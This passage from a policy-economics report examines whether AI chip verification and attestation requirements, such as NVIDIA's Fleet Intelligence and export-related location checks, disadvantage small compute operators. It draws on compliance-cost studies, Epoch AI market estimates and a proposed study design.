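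Aid to small firms would do little to change concentration as measured by the index. The 1,000 firms with 150 chips each would contribute about 0.002 points. If they all closed and a provider with 20% of the market bought their chips, the index would rise by about 62 points (21.5² − 20²), less than the 100-point rise that US regulators used as a threshold for scrutinising mergers.

The market for compliance tools can also become concentrated. Johnson and colleagues found that the use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, while the concentration index for that category rose from 3,825 to 5,985. Very few sites used these vendors, so the figures are weak evidence. But if attestation created a similar market for verifiers and key services, one or two companies could easily dominate it, regardless of what happened in the cloud market.

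### Privacy costs for users of cloud computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studies cloud computing, a market closer to AI compute. It compares EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR, using seven years of records from a global cloud provider that cover tens of thousands of firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with US firms.

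Demirer and colleagues used these changes to estimate how much the GDPR had raised the cost of using data. They first used differences in cloud prices to estimate how easily firms can replace stored data with computing. They then assumed that a hidden cost caused any change in the mix of data and computing that prices and industry trends couldn't explain. On average, the GDPR acted like a 22% increase in the price of data. The increase was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

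This disadvantage differs from the one in the formula above, because Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that grow with the amount of data. They left out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, so the full gap between small and large firms was probably wider. Their method assumes that EU and US firms would otherwise have followed the same technological trends. About 15% of the individual estimates are negative, which they attribute mostly to noise, but the averages by firm size should be more reliable.

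Small firms could have higher running costs with confidential computing too. Asad and Grunseid found a much bigger slowdown with standard software than with well-configured software. If small operators use the standard setup more often, they would lose a larger share of each chip-hour, however many chips they own. The GDPR result would hold here only if this difference in configuration skill persisted. It might not, because a chipmaker can improve the standard software for everyone, while nobody can automate most of a firm's privacy duties in the same way.

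The increase in the price of data raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%, because data and computing are a small share of most firms' spending. This is reassuring for the hospital, which spends far more on doctors and buildings than on GPUs, but much less so for the Malaysian company, whose whole business is selling compute.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several GDPR studies and similarly concludes that the costs were modest but that uniform duties weigh more heavily on small firms. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies that process data, which can change how the burden is split between small and large firms.

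### Why mid-sized firms can pay the most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest American firms spend a smaller share of their wage bill on compliance than mid-sized firms do. They estimated each firm's share by rating 19,636 work tasks on how closely they relate to regulation, then combining the ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

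The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly the tasks were defined. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At its peak, it was about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. The same pattern appeared among firms in the same industry and in 14 million job advertisements.

Trebbi and colleagues found support for two explanations, that large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists (the fixed-cost argument) and that small firms save money because many rules exempt them. The study found no evidence that weaker enforcement against small firms played a sizeable role.

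A verification rule with an exemption could have the same effect. Suppose operators with up to 760 H100s were exempt and everyone else had to pay $250,000 a year. An operator with 400 chips would pay nothing, one with 761 would pay $329 per chip and one with 16,384 would pay $15 per chip. The cost per chip would be highest just above the limit. Of the actual rules, BIS's remote-access threshold is closest to this example, although it counts only the compute that a data centre provides to restricted customers. NVIDIA's requirement and the Chip Security Act have no size limit, so the fixed-cost argument applies to even the smallest operators they cover.

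The result also doesn't show that small firms find compliance easy. Trebbi and colleagues measured what existing firms pay their own staff for compliance work. They didn't separately measure the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system, and firms that never opened because of that cost aren't in the data. They also left out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and compliance services. In surveys they cite, outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. The share could be much higher for attestation, because small owners often have to buy the expertise.

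The number of employees is also a poor measure of size for AI companies. A cloud provider could run thousands of GPUs with 30 people and count as tiny in this study. The result would hold for AI compute only if regulators exempted small owners based on how many chips they own, and those owners did most of the remaining work themselves.

### Staying below a size limit

When a rule applies only to firms above a certain size, some firms will avoid reaching that size. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied US rules that depend on a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors. At different times between 1992 and 2018, companies with a float below $25 million, $75 million or $700 million had lighter duties. Using filings from 1994 to 2018, the paper found unusually many companies just below each limit while it was in force but no such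 cluster in years when the limit didn't exist, which makes other explanations unlikely.

Companies mostly stayed below the limits by financing themselves with debt instead of shares, without changing their operations. Ewens and colleagues used this to estimate what the rules cost. A company will accept less suitable financing only if that costs it less than complying would, so for a company that is indifferent between the two, the extra cost of that financing equals the cost of compliance.

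The same reasoning works for chips. Suppose again that a duty costing $250,000 starts above 760 chips and each chip earns a margin of $1,000 a year. An operator with 800 chips could give up 40 and lose $40,000 a year, much less than the cost of the duty. Any operator with more than 760 but fewer than 1,010 chips would do better to shrink to 760. A researcher who saw an empty stretch between 760 and 1,010 chips, and knew the margin, could infer that the duty cost about $250,000.

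Compliance costs for listed companies were considerable. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated that each set of rules cost companies near the limits between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. Dharmapala, who also studied the $75 million limit, found that companies near it reduced their float by about $1.7 million, consistent with a compliance cost of $4 million to $6 million over time. GAO looked directly at audit fees in a sample of 98 companies. The fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the companies lost the exemption, then levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies, but the pattern suggests that temporary help in the first year could be useful.

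Similar behaviour in AI compute would require a sharp limit that owners can easily stay under. Chip holdings are in some ways easier to adjust than public float, because an owner can delay an order or set up a sister company to buy the rest. BIS makes the second option harder by counting linked data centres together. To detect it, researchers would need to know how many chips each operator has. Listed companies have to publish their float, but most chip owners don't have to disclose their holdings. Commerce could collect much of this information through the register in the Chip Security Act, at least for exported chips.

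Clustering below a limit doesn't prove that a rule shrinks the industry. Ewens and colleagues also found that compliance costs made companies less likely to list on the stock market, using data on 21,066 start-ups with venture capital. But removing all the estimated costs would have raised the yearly chance of listing after 2000 only from 0.95% to 1.4%, so the costs account for 7.4% of the fall in that chance from its pre-2000 level. The costs had no significant effect on whether listed companies left the stock market, probably because those companies had already paid some of the costs.

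Small AI clouds could respond in the same way if much of the cost of verification is upfront. Most existing operators would then stay in the market, but some companies considering entry would never buy chips. To measure this, researchers would have to follow companies that considered entering, because a list of existing operators leaves out those that gave up beforehand.

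## What the market for AI compute shows so far

It's too early to tell from market data whether verification changes who gets compute. The largest cloud companies increased their share of the world's AI chips in 2024 and 2025, but verification can't explain that increase. NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available only in May 2026, and that September Avellar and Grunewald listed ping-based location checks among the methods that nobody yet used to enforce export controls.

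### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting every chip into a number of H100s based on its top speed in 8-bit calculations.

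Epoch first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and prices. It then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. NVIDIA, for example, has said repeatedly that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. These customers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they provide a share $h$ of revenue and get a discount $d$, each dollar buys them

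$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. Epoch AI uses a discount of 5–10%, based on reported server prices. With half the revenue, the largest customers would then have 51–53% of the chips.

| Owner | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% of all AI compute; about 60% of NVIDIA compute |
| CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud | 852,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 811,000 to 866,000) |
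| xAI, an AI developer now owned by SpaceX | 550,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of NVIDIA compute |
| Smaller clouds, universities, governments and most other companies | Most of the remaining quarter of NVIDIA compute |

The last row is the relevant one for smaller organisations, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Epoch thinks neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are probably the most important group after the hyperscalers. It gives no separate figure for universities or governments. NVIDIA attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that support a country's own AI capacity, but companies seem to own most of those chips.

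Even the combined market share of all neoclouds would be weak evidence of how small ones are doing. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If CoreWeave grew while 50 small neoclouds closed, the combined share could still rise.

Small owners are also hard to detect in the totals. If xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of NVIDIA compute, the total is around 18 million. The 1,000 firms in the earlier example, with 150 chips each, would together own only about 0.8% of that.

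The ownership estimates also don't record where chips are. Epoch AI uses customs records for that, and its *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Export-related location checks would therefore mostly apply to the remaining 18%, which includes hyperscalers' foreign data centres as well as companies like the Malaysian one.

### Who uses them

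Many organisations use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest AI developers, based mainly on their disclosures about electrical power, their financial filings and analyses of their data centres.

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
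| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range for Google DeepMind alone is about 1.5 million wide, ten times the combined holdings of the 1,000 small firms. It's so wide because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

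OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the ownership figures count their compute as belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or another cloud company. Small tenants' compute is also counted as their provider's. If the hospital moved its 16-chip project from the Malaysian company to a hyperscaler, neither set of estimates would show it. Small users could get more compute while hyperscalers bought a larger share of the chips, if the hyperscalers rented them compute at an affordable price.

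Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. The remainder includes compute for Meta's advertising systems and Google Search as well as for university labs.

Some small organisations don't need to rent chips, because they can pay a company to run an open model for them. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 such companies outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model in November. Chip ownership and GPU rentals don't capture this use well, so a complete measure of access would have to include it.

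### How far NVIDIA's software has spread

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool to become official NVIDIA partners. NVIDIA set this condition before it announced its wider requirement.

The tool covers 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News warns against treating that number as a share of NVIDIA's fleet, because NVIDIA hasn't published the fleet's size. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, about five times as many as the tool covers.

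NVIDIA also doesn't break the figure down by operator size, but it could publish the number of operators in each of a few size bands. It would be best to do this before the requirement starts, because later figures will mix companies that wanted the software with companies that had to use it.

CSET has pointed out that location checks can't identify a chip's user, so even full data on uptake wouldn't show who benefits from the chips.

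### Attested GPUs for rent

Large clouds already rent out GPUs with isolation and attestation. Microsoft has offered virtual machines with an isolated H100 since 2024, and Google has a similar service. Start-ups such as Tinfoil have also sold access to AI models running on attested GPUs, so a small company can handle the software and the attestation. But a start-up can rent its hardware, so this doesn't show that a small owner of GPUs could do the same profitably.

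The price premium is harder to pin down than it looks. A fair comparison needs the same GPU, provider, region and contract length, with isolation on and off. Even if the two list prices are the same, the tenant pays more for each unit of work when isolation slows the chip down. At $2 per chip-hour, a 3.9% loss of throughput raises the effective price to

$$\frac{\$2}{1 - 0.039} \approx \$2.08.$$

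If badly configured software causes a loss of 30–40%, the effective price is $2.86 to $3.33. A small provider could therefore advertise a lower price than a hyperscaler and still be more expensive.

Prices from different months aren't comparable. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hourly rate for a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19. That drop of about 54 cents is larger than a 5% premium for attestation, which would be 36 cents. A researcher who compared an ordinary GPU in October with an attested one in November could therefore conclude that attestation makes GPUs cheaper.

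### Public computing programmes

Governments also give compute directly to researchers and small companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a Hopper GPU with a Grace processor. This is a lot of compute for British universities, but OpenAI uses about 320 times as much.

The EU's AI factories let start-ups and small companies use public supercomputers for free. In 2025, their entry-level allocation was up to 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 16 GPUs for 13 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that allocation would be worth $10,000. It is useful for testing an idea but far too small for the hospital's three-month project, which needs about 35,000 GPU-hours.

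These programmes can't require hardware-based isolation for all GPU workloads, because many of their machines don't support it. The Grace processor, for example, has neither AMD's SEV-SNP nor Intel's TDX. Dawn, the British programme's machine in Cambridge, uses Intel GPUs, so NVIDIA's attestation doesn't apply. In the EU, Italy's Leonardo has A100s, and Spain's MareNostrum 5 has H100s with Sapphire Rapids processors. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms includes neither setup.

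A researcher with patient records would therefore have to trust the supercomputer's operators. That may be acceptable, since a national computing centre has a reputation to protect and little reason to look at the data. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, has a separate branch, NAIRR Secure, for research with sensitive data. Attestation would probably be most useful in a branch like that, particularly if a hospital's lawyers wouldn't accept the operator's assurances.

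These programmes don't need to verify hardware to change who gets compute. They select users by eligibility and project quality, then pay for the chips. If British universities gained compute after 2025, Isambard-AI would be a much more likely cause than attestation.

### Licences, supply, money and power

In late November, the Malaysian company could have passed every location check and still not received new chips. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Faisal says NVIDIA halted the shipments while it worked out how to comply with the new export rules. For now, licences matter far more there than verification.

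A cloud provider's customers also affect its access to NVIDIA chips. In early November, Stan (2026) described a demand from NVIDIA that its cloud partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). According to Faisal, some distributors went further and refused to supply anyone who rents any capacity to Chinese companies. NVIDIA now reportedly also wants a list of each neocloud's customers and how much capacity they need before it allocates chips, and may take chips back if a data centre is late.

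Those conditions favour companies with long contracts, such as a provider that has signed a large developer for three years and can easily name its customer. A small cloud that rents out chips by the hour can't say who will be using them months ahead. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so providers that win its business can show NVIDIA and their banks a very large order.

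Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though Epoch estimates that the computing power of those sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Klein (2026) describes tight supplies of both GPUs and memory in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*. He calculates that US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of the country's output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its long-run average. Small buyers are competing for the same chips as the companies making these investments.

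NVIDIA also helps to finance some neoclouds. It has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion, but a neocloud benefits only if it raises its own financing, builds the data centre and gets NVIDIA's approval. A company with 400 chips would struggle to raise that financing.

Companies that already have chips may still lack the power to run them. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 GPUs in stock at the end of 2025, waiting for data-centre capacity to come online. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, so the Malaysian company's 400 use around 0.6 megawatts before cooling. The same number of B300s would need about 0.9 megawatts. If its landlord can't supply the extra power, the company can't upgrade all its chips, even with the right paperwork.

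Rough figures for a company with 400 chips help to put verification in proportion:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Automated location checks | $9,200 a year |
| Full-time verification specialist | $240,000 a year |
| Missing a hyperscaler's 5–10% discount on a $12 million purchase | $600,000 to $1.2 million, once |
| Three-month licence delay for another 400 chips | $1.2 million of postponed revenue |
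| Lasting 7% fall in rental rates, if the chips are B300s | $1.3 million a year |

Automated location checks cost very little compared with the other items. A specialist's salary would total $960,000 over four years, about as much as the extra amount the company pays because it doesn't get a hyperscaler's discount.

### How market shares can mislead

A change in market shares after a verification rule isn't evidence that the rule caused it, because all these other forces also affect market shares. For example, NVIDIA had recently introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool, when its revenue from customers other than hyperscalers grew faster than its revenue from hyperscalers in the quarter that ended in January 2026. This doesn't show that verification helped smaller buyers. The other customers include CoreWeave, xAI and national projects, and nothing suggests that any of them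 got chips because of the tool.

The data for late 2026 will be even harder to interpret. Faisal reports that thousands of B300s intended for Chinese-rented data centres went on the resale market after the November rules. Some small clouds may therefore get chips they couldn't have bought in the summer. If they install Fleet Intelligence in the same month, it will look as though they got the chips because they were verified, when they actually got them because other buyers had to leave the market. Meanwhile, a verified company in Malaysia might get no chips because of its location.

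A comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the rule. It should consist of operators that face the same chip shortage, prices and licence requirements but don't have to verify their hardware. The hyperscalers are a poor choice because they get discounts and can finance their own data centres. Small American clouds would be better because NVIDIA's requirement doesn't cover them, but they are still an imperfect match because they don't need export licences.

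The timing of NVIDIA's requirement does little to help researchers isolate its effect. Southeast Asian companies that wanted partner status had to register a few weeks before NVIDIA announced its wider requirement, so in principle researchers could compare them with companies elsewhere, such as in India. But the export rules took effect in between and made licences compulsory in four Southeast Asian countries. If deliveries to Malaysia fell, it would be almost impossible to tell how much was due to NVIDIA's requirement and how much to the export rules.

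### A study that could measure the effect

No study can yet have measured how NVIDIA's wider requirement affects access, because the company hasn't given a start date. Researchers therefore still have time to collect data before it starts.

A rule with a size limit would give researchers a natural comparison. Suppose Commerce required location checks from January 2028 for foreign owners of more than 500 chips, and gave smaller owners an extra year. Researchers could compare owners of 500 to 700 chips with owners of 300 to 500 in the same countries. The main outcome could be the share of chip orders that arrive within six months. If $A$ and $B$ are the average shares for owners above and below the limit, the estimated effect is

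$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose that after the rule, the share rises from 60% to 66% among larger owners, who are above the limit, and from 58% to 70% among smaller owners, who are below it. The smaller owners gained 12 percentage points, probably because chips became easier to get. The larger owners gained only six, so the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of six points.

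The result assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the rule, which researchers could check with a year or two of earlier data. They should also group owners by how many chips they had before Commerce announced the limit, because some would stay below it on purpose. If sellers diverted chips from the larger owners to the smaller ones, the estimate would exaggerate the harm, since the comparison group would have gained from the rule.

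Finding enough operators could be the biggest problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, when the typical share is $p$, a common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With one order per operator and a typical share of 60%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would require 384 operators on each side of the limit. Epoch knows of at least dozens of neoclouds, and most won't have close to 500 chips. Researchers would need to include universities and other companies, follow several orders from each operator, or measure waiting times in days, which provide more information than a yes-or-no result.

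A lottery would be a better way to test whether support helps. If a government could afford to give 200 small operators access to a shared verifier and 400 applied, it could choose among them at random. A year later, researchers could compare how many operators in each group had working attestation and how many chip-hours they had bought or sold. If the winners were much more likely to have attestation but had no more compute or customers than the others, the support would have solved the technical problem without improving access. An ordinary grant programme would show this less clearly, because the strongest applicants usually win.

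NVIDIA already has much of the data for such studies, including which neoclouds asked for chips, how many they got, who their customers are and which of their GPUs run Fleet Intelligence. But it has an interest in showing that its requirement is harmless, so it would be better for independent researchers to analyse the records under a confidentiality agreement.
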